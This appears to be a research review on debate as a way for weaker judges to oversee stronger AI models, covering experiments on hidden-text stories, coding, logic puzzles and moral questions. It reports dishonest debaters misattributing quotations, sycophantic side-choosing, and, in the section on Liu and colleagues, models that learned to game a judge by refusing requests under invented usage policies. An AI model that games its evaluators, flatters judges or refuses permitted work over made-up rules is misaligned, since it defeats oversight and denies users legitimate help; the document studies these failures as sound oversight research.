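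Best-of-N sampling also put little pressure on the judge. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains stopped after 16 versions. Most of the tests used GPT-4-Turbo both to select the arguments and to judge the debates. When the researchers instead selected arguments with GPT-4's base model, which has not been trained as a chatbot, accuracy rose less clearly with persuasiveness. But the upward trend persisted when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged debates that GPT-4-Turbo had helped to optimize.

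There is less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters, built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, with human judges. As expected, people were less accurate with both than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, although model judges had rated them 139 Elo points apart. People and models evidently find different things persuasive, so optimizing a debater to persuade a model may not improve it in the same way for people.

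Dan Valentine, one of the researchers, later wrote that he would not be surprised if debaters broke the link altogether by using strange adversarial strategies against a model judge. He would not count that heavily against debate, because he thinks current models are much more vulnerable to such attacks than people are. He reported that GPT-4 and human judges agreed with each other much more often in debates than in consultancies.

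Anthony Fleming repeated the experiment with little computing power and without optimizing the debaters to be more persuasive, and still found that debate could help.

### A genuine quotation from the wrong speaker

One debate in Khan and colleagues' collection was about what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator are both visitors from other planets. When the narrator asks Paul why he has come to Earth, Paul says he is doing research for a meat company whose customers like humanoid flesh. The narrator replies that he scouts for places where thrill-seeking tourists can watch wars.

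Debater A had the correct answer, that Paul was looking for a source of protein, and quoted what Paul says about meat. Debater B had to argue that Paul was scouting for tourists. Both quotations were genuine, but Debater B quoted the narrator's reply and attributed it to Paul.

In the second round, A pointed out that the narrator had said those words, but supported this only by repeating its first quotation. B now claimed that Paul had said both things and that the meat was a minor detail. In the last round, A used the same quotation a third time. B invented a sequence in which the narrator asks the question and Paul gives the answer about tourists.

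The human judge complained that no verified text showed who was speaking, and chose B with 55 percent confidence because B's statement had the highlighting of a verified quotation. The program had confirmed that the words were in the story, and the judge took this as a sign that B was also right about the speaker.

A never quoted a line in the story that would have helped. Straight after the speech about tourists, Paul frowns and objects that the practice "could spoil an awful lot of good meat." Khan and colleagues presented this debate as an example of the most common cause of failure, which was the honest debater choosing poor quotations. Human judges were wrong in 12 percent of debates, and this happened in 67 percent of those cases. In 26 percent the honest debater had not responded properly to its opponent, and in 25 percent the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. A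 failed debate could have more than one cause.

In another debate, the honest debater won by choosing a better quotation. A boy called Eddie goes on a hike with his friend Teena, and the dishonest debater claimed that he taught her about isotopes on the way, quoting a real explanation by Eddie. The honest debater quoted a question from Teena's mother, which showed that Eddie gave the explanation over dinner, after the hike. The judge chose the right answer with 85 percent confidence. In both debates the dishonest debater quoted real text but misrepresented its context, and the verdict depended on whether the honest debater found the passage that exposed this.

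### Finding evidence or reasoning better

These examples suggest an objection to the whole line of work. The judge sees only the parts of the text that the debaters quote, so debate might help only because it is a good way of finding the relevant passages. If so, we can learn little from the results about supervising a system that reasons better than its supervisor. Irving made a related point when he told Quanta Magazine that debaters need some advantage over the judge, and that in these tests their advantage was knowledge. The results might be different for a task that depends on reasoning.

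Khan and colleagues ran several ablations, or versions of an experiment with one component removed or changed, that help test the objection. The most direct one separated quotations from arguments. Parrish and colleagues had found that people who could skim the story gained from excerpts but not from added arguments. It was unclear whether the same would hold for a judge who could not see the story. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debaters give a GPT-4-Turbo judge only quotations, only arguments, or both.

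The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, since without quotations a dishonest debater could lie more easily and the judge had no way to check. It was most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made it much less accurate, because the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find such debates more natural to read.

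*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which reuses this setting, argues that hiding the text makes the outcome depend more on reasoning skill, since the judge has only the arguments to go on. The quotations-only result is evidence against this, because the judge did best when it saw quotations without any arguments.

Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in debates of up to six rounds, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second. In a one-round debate, both debaters write their opening statements at the same time and never respond to each other, so two opposing statements with quotations were enough for model judges. In consultancy, judges did become more accurate with more rounds, and Khan and colleagues suggested that the judge became less trusting as it asked more questions.

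Letting the judge ask questions during a debate did not change the accuracy of human judges and reduced that of model judges. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since a judge can use questions to steer the debaters towards whatever seems most uncertain. The result also weakens the idea that Michael and colleagues succeeded because their judges asked questions.

All of this supports the objection, but the comparison with consultancy complicates it. The consultant could also quote the story, had the same total number of words and used the same best-of-16 sampling. The model judge still scored only 54 percent, compared with 76 percent in debate, because a consultant arguing for the wrong answer left out the passages that contradicted it. In 74 percent of the failed consultancies with human judges, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In this setting, debate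 added a search for evidence by two parties with opposite interests. That could be valuable to a supervisor with far too many documents to read, even if it doesn't help with difficult reasoning.

The exchange of arguments may matter more to people. Khan and colleagues did not test human judges with quotations alone or vary the number of rounds for them. In a survey of 16 judges, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations. But none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44 percent said that more than three rounds would be useful. In the debate about Eddie's hike, for example, a reply helped.

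Even as a way of finding evidence, the method needs something the judge can trust. Bowman made it a general condition of the research programme that the judge should be able to check the debaters' evidence. Khan and colleagues expected debates in other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. They did not know how well the approach would work when an answer depends on a whole scientific literature instead of one short story. A model may also have learned facts that it cannot trace to any source, and a quotation checker cannot verify those.

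In earlier work, Khan and colleagues also tested debate without a hidden text. GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten standard benchmarks, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On every benchmark except TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, debate was less accurate than asking one model. They also had GPT-4 debate in front of a weaker judge, Claude 2, on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from many subjects. Claude 2 did no better with the debates than when it answered alone.

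*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate may help most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. This explanation is consistent with both sets of results. A judge who has never seen the story starts near chance and has few beliefs about it to change.

These tests leave open whether debate can improve reasoning, because the tasks changed along with the judge's access. A long story contains passages that seem to support either answer, whereas a wrong answer to an exam question can be very hard to defend. Debaters often conceded or admitted the errors in their own solutions. The researchers thought GPT-4 didn't know enough to argue persuasively for either side on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. They also suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing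 arguments to benefit from them, and recommended trying a weaker judge again once better models were available.

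## Tasks where the judge sees the whole problem

Debates about a hidden text don't show whether debate also helps a judge who can see the whole problem but is less able than the debaters to solve it. Khan and colleagues found no benefit in early tests of this, which were a minor part of their work. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a much larger comparison in 2024, and a small group called Palaestra Research published three reports in 2026. Their results range from large gains to large losses, depending on the models, the tasks and the baseline.

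### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues took 128 two-option questions from each of nine tasks. In three of the tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of the answer to a GPQA science question. The judge saw everything in five others, which the researchers called closed. These were GPQA without the explanations, MMLU exam questions, TruthfulQA, school maths problems in which the options were two short programs, and artificial logic puzzles in which the wrong option was a sound chain of reasoning with statements negated. The ninth task had college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

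Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, who wrote at the same time for three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could read images. When the researchers assigned the sides, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in all three groups of tasks. Debate compared less favourably with direct answering.

| Judge | Hidden text (3 tasks) | Closed (5 tasks) | Images (1 task) |
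|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain from debate | Worse with debate | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate | Better with debate (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better with debate | No significant difference (p = 0.10) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better with debate | Worse with debate | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro provide the best test of debate on the closed tasks, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters as capable as itself. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro slightly or not at all. A p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence in an experiment with this many comparisons. Even on the hidden-text tasks, every judge did better reading the text itself than reading a debate about it.

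One possible reason is that developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, not on judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suggested training models to judge them. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made them less accurate, perhaps because weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate.

The researchers also read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's case, but the judge did not use this. The other 12 were about TruthfulQA, and in half of these the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it to suit its answer. More persuasive debaters would not obviously have helped with either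 problem.

### When the model picks its side

Kenton and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the stronger model defended the answer it preferred. They reused the existing sessions in which a model's assigned answer matched the answer it gave on its own.

In open consultancy, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. In open debate, where an opponent argued for the other option, the judge rejected the first debater's wrong choices much more often, but also rejected more of its right ones. On the closed tasks and the image questions, these effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy was about the same in both formats. On the hidden-text tasks, open consultancy was more accurate. Even so, open debate would be less likely to reward the model's mistakes in training.

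The researchers paired five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the best of four arguments, in one-round debates judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the hidden-text tasks, the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings. On the closed tasks, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less from debater to debater. The right answer was easier to defend, but that advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's strength. Debater skill may have mattered less on these tasks because a judge who can see the problem depends less on what the debaters say. The stronger trend that Khan and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to the QuALITY stories.

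### Models that write their own answers

A two-option question guarantees that one debater is right, but in real work a model often writes a single answer, which may be wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debates in which the models wrote their own solutions and the judge could mark each one right or wrong. In the dual-proposer format, two models each wrote a solution and then argued. In the single-proposer format, one model wrote a solution and another criticised it.

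The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python programming problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The researchers tried both formats with and without best-of-four selection of the speeches, which made 16 comparisons.

Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 comparisons, tied in four and won in one. The judge usually did as well or better when it saw only the proposed solutions, without speeches. Debate's one win came on ARC-AGI with GPT-5-mini, one proposer and best-of-four selection, where debate scored 80.1 percent and consultancy 75.0. Without selection, debate scored 72.6 percent and consultancy 78.0, so selection helped debate and hurt consultancy. Debate's best score was only about two points above consultancy's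 best.

The worst results came from programming problems that both GPT-5-mini proposers got wrong. Judges were right 62 percent of the time in consultancy but 11 percent in debate. Elasky and Nakasako thought the judge saw two confident models answering each other's objections and assumed that at least one must be right.

In a later paper, from May 2026, Elasky and colleagues attributed the false acceptances on BigCodeBench to another cause, errors in the benchmark. One problem asked for a series of dates with both endpoints included. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted both, but the programs failed the test, so the judge's decisions counted as errors. The researchers had repaired some of the benchmark's problems before the February experiments, but a later, mostly automated audit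 flagged 646 of the original 1,140.

Faulty tests cannot explain all of debate's losses. Half of the 16 comparisons used ARC-AGI, where a solution is correct only if it matches the hidden grid. Debate won or tied only five comparisons, so at least three of its losses came from ARC-AGI.

### A critic who may agree

For the May experiments, Elasky and colleagues dropped the dual-proposer format, used more capable models and chose harder tasks with more reliable answer keys. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI.

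In this version of proposer-critic debate, the proposer writes a solution, and the critic says whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange speeches for two rounds, writing at the same time and keeping to their positions. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. It cannot run the program, so it has to trace the code by hand or check a proposed rule against the example grids.

The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. The researchers also tested the judge with the solution alone, and with only the solution and the critic's opening statement. They generally used the same solution in all four formats.

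### Why accuracy is not enough

If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything scores 70 percent accuracy without catching a single error. Elasky and colleagues therefore measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's handling of correct and incorrect solutions. It averages two scores between 0 and 1:

F1 for correct solutions = 2 × correct solutions accepted / (2 × correct solutions accepted + all wrong verdicts)

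F1 for incorrect solutions = 2 × incorrect solutions rejected / (2 × incorrect solutions rejected + all wrong verdicts)

The judge who accepts everything makes 30 mistakes. Its F1 for correct solutions is 140 / 170, or 0.82, and its F1 for incorrect solutions is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. Suppose another judge accepts 65 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 30 incorrect ones. Its F1 scores are 0.87 and 0.60, so its macro-F1 is 0.73. Accuracy is 10 points higher, at 80 percent instead of 70, while macro-F1 is 32 points higher. The same improvement can therefore look much larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy.

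### Three gains and two null results

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added the changes in plain accuracy in their June 2026 post *When does debate help a weak judge?* The table compares debate with open consultancy, in percentage points. The solve rates are how often each model found a correct solution by itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solve rates (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 | Change in accuracy |
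|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | +7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | +0.6 |

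The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, but the two estimates for logic puzzles are imprecise because there were only about 120 puzzles. For the Claude pairing, the 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 26 points of macro-F1. The results in the bottom two rows are consistent with a small benefit, though probably not one above 3 to 5 points.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge accepted incorrect solutions. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, these false acceptances made up 18.3 percent of all verdicts in consultancy and 8.3 percent in debate. False rejections stayed below 1 percent in both.

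Claude Opus 4.5, the judge in the logic puzzles, often failed to find the rule behind a puzzle when it saw only the solution, and so rejected correct grids. These false rejections were 21.0 percent of its verdicts, and they dropped to 2.5 percent when the proposer explained its solution. But the explanation also made incorrect grids more convincing, and false acceptances rose from 16.0 to 27.7 percent. Adding a critic brought false acceptances down to 18.5 percent, while false rejections stayed low.

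In the three successful pairings, debate beat judging the solution alone by 15 to 19 points of macro-F1, a substantial gain that Kenton and colleagues did not find on their closed tasks. But the two experiments differ in more than format. The 2026 models are far more capable, and a proposed program or grid can have a specific flaw that a critic can demonstrate.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

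Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two requirements. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The critic-judge gap is the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the solution. The gap was large in the three successful pairings. It was slightly negative for the gpt-oss pairing and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pairing, so those judges had little to gain from the critic. The difference between how well the stronger model verifies solutions and how well it produces them did not predict the results. Every debater was better at verifying than at solving, including the two whose judges gained nothing.

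To see whether judges checked the arguments, the researchers had Claude Opus fill out a questionnaire on samples of transcripts. One question was whether the judge had worked something out for itself. In the successful pairings, judges did so in 91 to 100 percent of their correct verdicts after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 percent of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31 percent after debate. For the smaller Qwen judge, the rate was 67 percent after consultancy and 53 percent after debate. When the judge saw only the critic's opening, the rate was 16 percent for gpt-oss and 25 percent for the smaller Qwen judge.

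One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching structure of connected points, whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that were too small to be possible. Without a debate, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, mostly retraced the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic correctly stated the smallest possible total. The judge worked out this minimum itself, constructed a test that neither debater had tried, and found that the program produced a tree with the wrong total.

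The gpt-oss judge handled a similar warning badly. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic identified zero as the failing input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table of test results in which the program printed 1 for zero, citing a special case that did not exist in the code. It accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

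This resembles the logic puzzles in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where honest debaters found the flaw but the judge still chose the wrong side. In both experiments, the stronger model had the useful information, but the judge could not use it.

The evidence for the checking half of the condition is weaker than it appears from the rates. No human had confirmed the reviewer's labels, and one of the judges it assessed was another Claude Opus model. The successful judges also ended up about as accurate as their critics, so copying the critic would have worked nearly as well. After debates, the judges were right about 88, 92 and 81 percent of the time, while the critics' own assessments were right about 89, 91 and 78 percent of the time.

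The June post is more doubtful, describing the judge's behaviour as "likely just rubber stamping" despite the instructions to check. The larger Qwen judge correctly classified 87.5% of cases where the critic was right and 46.6% of cases where the critic was wrong. The latter cases were probably also harder, so the difference overstates the critic's influence. Still, if the judge mostly adopts the critic's opinion, it adds little supervision of its own.

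### One critique against several rounds

The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 percent of cases, and the small differences in macro-F1 were not significant. On the logic puzzles, leaving out the later speeches cut the estimated cost per puzzle from $0.49 to $0.13 with the Gemini models and from $1.55 to $0.76 with the Claude models.

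Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. In their one-round debates, the two debaters wrote their opening arguments independently. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic read the proposer's solution before responding, so the two had already had a short exchange, and letting them continue made no difference.

Rebuttals might still be useful in training. Elasky and colleagues make no claim about this, because they measured only the verdicts of debates between models that had not been trained to win them. Even without that training, the critics objected to some correct code, and these mistaken objections affected between 3 and 11 percent of all solutions. In one case, a critic traced a correct program, left out a step that updated a counter, and concluded that the program failed. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic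 repeated the same faulty trace. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge might invent more such flaws if the proposer had no chance to answer.

### How much depends on the prompt and the judge

The judge's original prompt was elaborate, telling it to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example and find a specific failing input before rejecting a program. In some debates, the larger Qwen judge responded by inventing a bug in a correct program that both debaters had accepted. The researchers therefore tried a simpler prompt. They also replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The table gives macro-F1 on the programming problems.

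| Judge and prompt | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 points (not significant) |

Debate scores hardly changed, and the gain shrank because the judge got better at working without a critic. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that had hurt the consultancy judge's performance, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. The smaller gain with a stronger judge fits their explanation, since a critic is less useful to a judge of equal ability.

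For gpt-oss, the simpler prompt lowered scores in every format, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts in an unreadable form. Debate still gave no gain. The researchers did not repeat the logic puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the two largest remaining gains in macro-F1 have not been checked against the change that halved the third.

Debate also uses more computing power than consultancy, because a second model has to read the solution and respond. To see whether this explained the gain, the researchers tried two consultants who each wrote and defended a solution. Adding a second consultant did not help as much as adding a critic. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, it raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points compared with one consultant, which was not significant. For the smaller pairing, it lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

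The control is incomplete, though. The second consultant defended a different solution instead of giving the judge another look at the first solution. The researchers also did not run the control on the logic puzzles or try giving the extra computation to the judge, for example by collecting several verdicts and taking the majority.

### Competition mathematics

The May paper left out mathematics because a final answer can be a poor measure of a solution's quality. In one pilot debate, the final number was right, but the proposer had not justified a crucial step and the critic accepted it anyway. The June post added three sets of competition problems, after the researchers corrected many of the answers in one set. The post reported macro-F1 for three pairings.

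| Debater and judge | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairings as successes, which brings the total to five out of eight, and debate did beat consultancy in both. But in mathematics, every judge did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone, because the proposer's defence led it to accept more wrong answers. Compared with the solution alone, debate was about 5 points better for the larger Qwen pairing, almost the same for gpt-oss and 5 points worse for the smaller Qwen pairing. The gpt-oss critic only undid the harm done by the proposer's speeches, so leaving out the speeches would have worked equally well.

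The gpt-oss result also complicates the proposed condition. With the same pair of models, debate gave no gain on code but a 6-point gain over consultancy in mathematics, so the benefit depends on the task and the baseline as well as the models. Elasky and colleagues advise testing the critic and the judge on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on debate. This test is practical for code, but it requires an answer key.

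They also call the condition a hypothesis, since they derived it from five pairings. Both halves held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so the May results can't show which half matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the difference. In every pairing, the debater and the judge came from the same developer's model family, so they may share blind spots. A critic from another family might catch different errors.

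### Whether this is still debate

Discussing the June post, Julian Michael objected that a critic who is free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning one model helping another to mark an answer. He thinks research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial case. The 2018 proposal relies on conflict between the debaters to protect the judge when neither can be trusted. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments had no reason to mislead anyone, so the results support a more modest claim, that an honest and competent second opinion can help a weaker judge.

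The researchers accepted that their format is not adversarial. They chose it because it made for the fairest comparison with open consultancy, and partly on the advice of Zachary Kenton, who has worked on a similar cooperative form of debate. They also described how it could become a training game. If the proposer and critic disagreed, one would gain reward and the other would lose it. If they agreed, both would lose reward if they were wrong and receive nothing otherwise. The penalty would discourage them from approving bad work together, but applying it requires someone to discover that both are wrong. When the models agree, the judge has no dissenting argument to go on. The researchers plan to train models both with this scheme and with strictly opposed rewards.

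Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because debate judges accept fewer solutions. The researchers calculated that random judges with the same acceptance rates would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy on the larger Qwen pairing's programming problems. That is a gap of about 1 point, compared with the 14 they had observed. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected, so a random judge can't raise it by accepting fewer solutions. By that measure, debate still beat consultancy by 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairings from May.

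## Free-form debate and questions without a settled answer

Elasky and colleagues could count their judges' mistakes because every program and grid was either right or wrong. Much of the work people would like help supervising isn't simply right or wrong. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael's example is a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, where a supervisor who doesn't understand the science or its implications can't give useful feedback. Michael and colleagues had already warned that debate might behave differently on political or ethical questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which reports an experiment in mathematics, includes a similar caution about value judgments and tasks where it is unclear what counts as correct.

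In free-form debate, the debaters argue in ordinary prose without a fixed structure, whether or not the question has a settled answer. Bowman described debate as an unstructured dialogue between the debaters and the judge. The students argued freely about the short stories, even though the questions had correct answers. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of this format. A weakness in the format, such as letting a debater overwhelm the judge with loosely connected points, could spoil a debate about arithmetic as easily as one about ethics. The claims about COVID-19 and climate change in *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) are controversial, but they are still true or false.

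### What to measure without an answer key

Without an agreed answer there is no judge accuracy to report, so researchers have to measure something else, and every substitute can mislead.

Expert consensus, the closest substitute for sandwiching, works well when the experts agree, but then the question arguably has an answer and is just hard. If the experts split six to four, the majority view is a weak standard. Keeping only the questions with high agreement excludes the open-ended ones from the test.

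One way around this is to use the split in people's preferences as the target. If 60 percent of people prefer one option, a judge that gives that option a probability of 60 percent would get full marks. But this rewards the judge for predicting opinion. If a debater raised a good point that few people had considered, and the judge rightly changed its mind, the judge's score would go down.

A stronger model can also serve as the reference and mark thousands of verdicts at low cost. But the debaters may be strong models too, with preferences and blind spots similar to those of the reference model. The judge could then agree with it more often after a debate simply because the debaters had passed on an opinion they shared with the reference model.

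Persuasion rates, such as the win rates that Khan and colleagues used, don't require a reference answer. But a debater who wins 70 percent of the time may have had the better case or the better tricks, and the win rate doesn't distinguish between them. User ratings have a similar weakness. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek (2026) measured the perceived usefulness of feedback on finished papers and treated whether AI should referee papers as a separate question.

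Consistency is the last common substitute. The experimenter rewords the question or swaps the order of the arguments and checks whether the verdict stays the same. A change means that something irrelevant influenced the judge, but a judge can also be consistently wrong. For example, a judge who ignored the debate and always chose the more conventional answer would pass every such test.

Agreement between models can also be misleading. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues studied groups of models discussing subjects such as policy and city planning. They warn that consensus, majority votes and scores from a model judge can all miss cases where the models flatter one another, one model dominates, or they agree too soon. These models were holding discussions rather than debating before a judge, but an experimenter who used agreement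 to score judged debates would face the same problem.

These substitutes reveal harm better than they reveal benefit. If the verdict depends on who spoke last, that is a fault whatever the right answer is, but no comparable observation would show that a verdict on a moral dilemma had become more correct. An experiment on open-ended questions may therefore report only problems partly because it could not detect benefits.

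### A reference that models learned to fool

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether smaller model judges could train other models on general requests, including creative writing, where nobody can check directly whether a response is right. The study did not involve debate, but it showed how badly a model reference can fail.

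For the experiment, they treated the verdicts of one relatively strong model, gpt-oss-120B, as the truth. It gave responses a score from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues then trained smaller judges, all from the Qwen3 family, to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score straight away. Others reasoned first, having learned from the reference model's own reasoning, and went through a further stage of reinforcement learning with this reward for a valid score:

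reward for the judge = 1 − (judge's score − reference's score)² / 81

The experiment measured a judge's accuracy by its agreement with gpt-oss-120B, which supplied the reference. A judge that matched the reference got the full reward of 1, and one that was three points off got about 0.89.

Next, the small judges supplied the reward for training three other models, and gpt-oss-120B scored the results on 1,000 new requests. Models trained by the judges that did not reason showed ordinary reward hacking. Their scores from the training judge kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120B started to fall. An experimenter comparing the two scores would have noticed the problem.

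Models trained by the reasoning judges also scored very well with the reference. When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the models had learned to refuse the request for breaking a usage policy, invent a policy that fitted the request, and then declare the refusal appropriate. The reference gave these responses high scores even though Liu and colleagues had already added instructions to guard against attempts to trick it.

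The same strategy worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much more capable systems. So checking with a second model would not have exposed the problem, although this was a weak check because OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120B and GPT-4.1.

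Testing the small judges in advance would not have helped much either. After training, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the reference to a similar degree on a fixed set of responses. The large difference appeared only when other models were trained against them.

Liu and colleagues found that training with a model judge caused harm, but their experiment does not show whether an opponent would have prevented it. An opponent might well have pointed out that the usage policy did not exist. But if a debate experiment used gpt-oss-120B as its reference and judges came to agree with it more often, someone would have to read the transcripts to tell whether debate had helped or the debaters had found arguments that fool both judge and reference.

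### Arguing for and against a belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, noted an ambiguity in the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In experiments with an answer key, the "liar" is the debater assigned the wrong option. But a debater who believes a false claim isn't lying, and may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the truth. Carro and colleagues therefore measured what the debaters believed and chose questions without a right answer, where arguing honestly can only mean arguing for what one believes.

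The researchers collected 300 questions. Most described a moral choice, and 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had access to all the information the debaters had.

In this experiment, a model's "belief" is an answer it gives steadily. Carro and colleagues put each question to each model five times and took the most common answer. They then reworded each question and dropped it if any of the four models changed its answer, which left 145 questions. They also sorted these by the moral norms in conflict and found that each model settled such conflicts in a stable way. For example, when a character had to break either the law or a promise, the models consistently chose to obey the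 law.

Carro and colleagues had a model read a description of the judge and choose which side to defend before a consultancy or a debate in which the two sides took turns. They wrote each description to clash with the model's own belief. For example, a model that had put doing one's duty ahead of retribution read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models tended to pick the side that the described judge would like over the side they believed. The descriptions were fictional, since the real judge was told to be objective.

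This is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, and the researchers could detect it without an answer key. A milder reading is that the models were choosing a side in a contest to persuade someone, and a human debater who wanted to win might make the same choice without changing their opinion. The behaviour becomes a problem if developers train models with open debate, where the side a model picks is also its answer, because the model would then learn to give each judge the answer that judge already favoured.

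To measure persuasion, Carro and colleagues had every pair of models debate every question, with each model arguing both sides. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. When the two sides wrote at the same time, the judge read each debate twice, the second time with the arguments swapped, producing 24 verdicts per question, or about 3,500 in all. The researchers gave every model one Elo rating for arguing for its beliefs and another for arguing against them. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

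Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they found the same advantage in consultancy, where nobody refutes anything, so refutation can't fully explain it.

The effect of a debater's belief is also hard to separate from the strength of its position. Suppose all four debaters think that a person should obey the law instead of keeping a promise. The model that argues for obeying the law is then always the sincere one. If it usually wins, sincerity may have made it more convincing, or obeying the law may be the easier side to defend. The judge, another chatbot with similar training, may also have favoured that side before reading the arguments. Dropping every question on which a model wavered probably made this worse, because the remaining questions were more likely to have one side that all the models found attractive. Questions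 on which the debaters held different beliefs would be a better test, since the same position would be sincere for one model and insincere for another.

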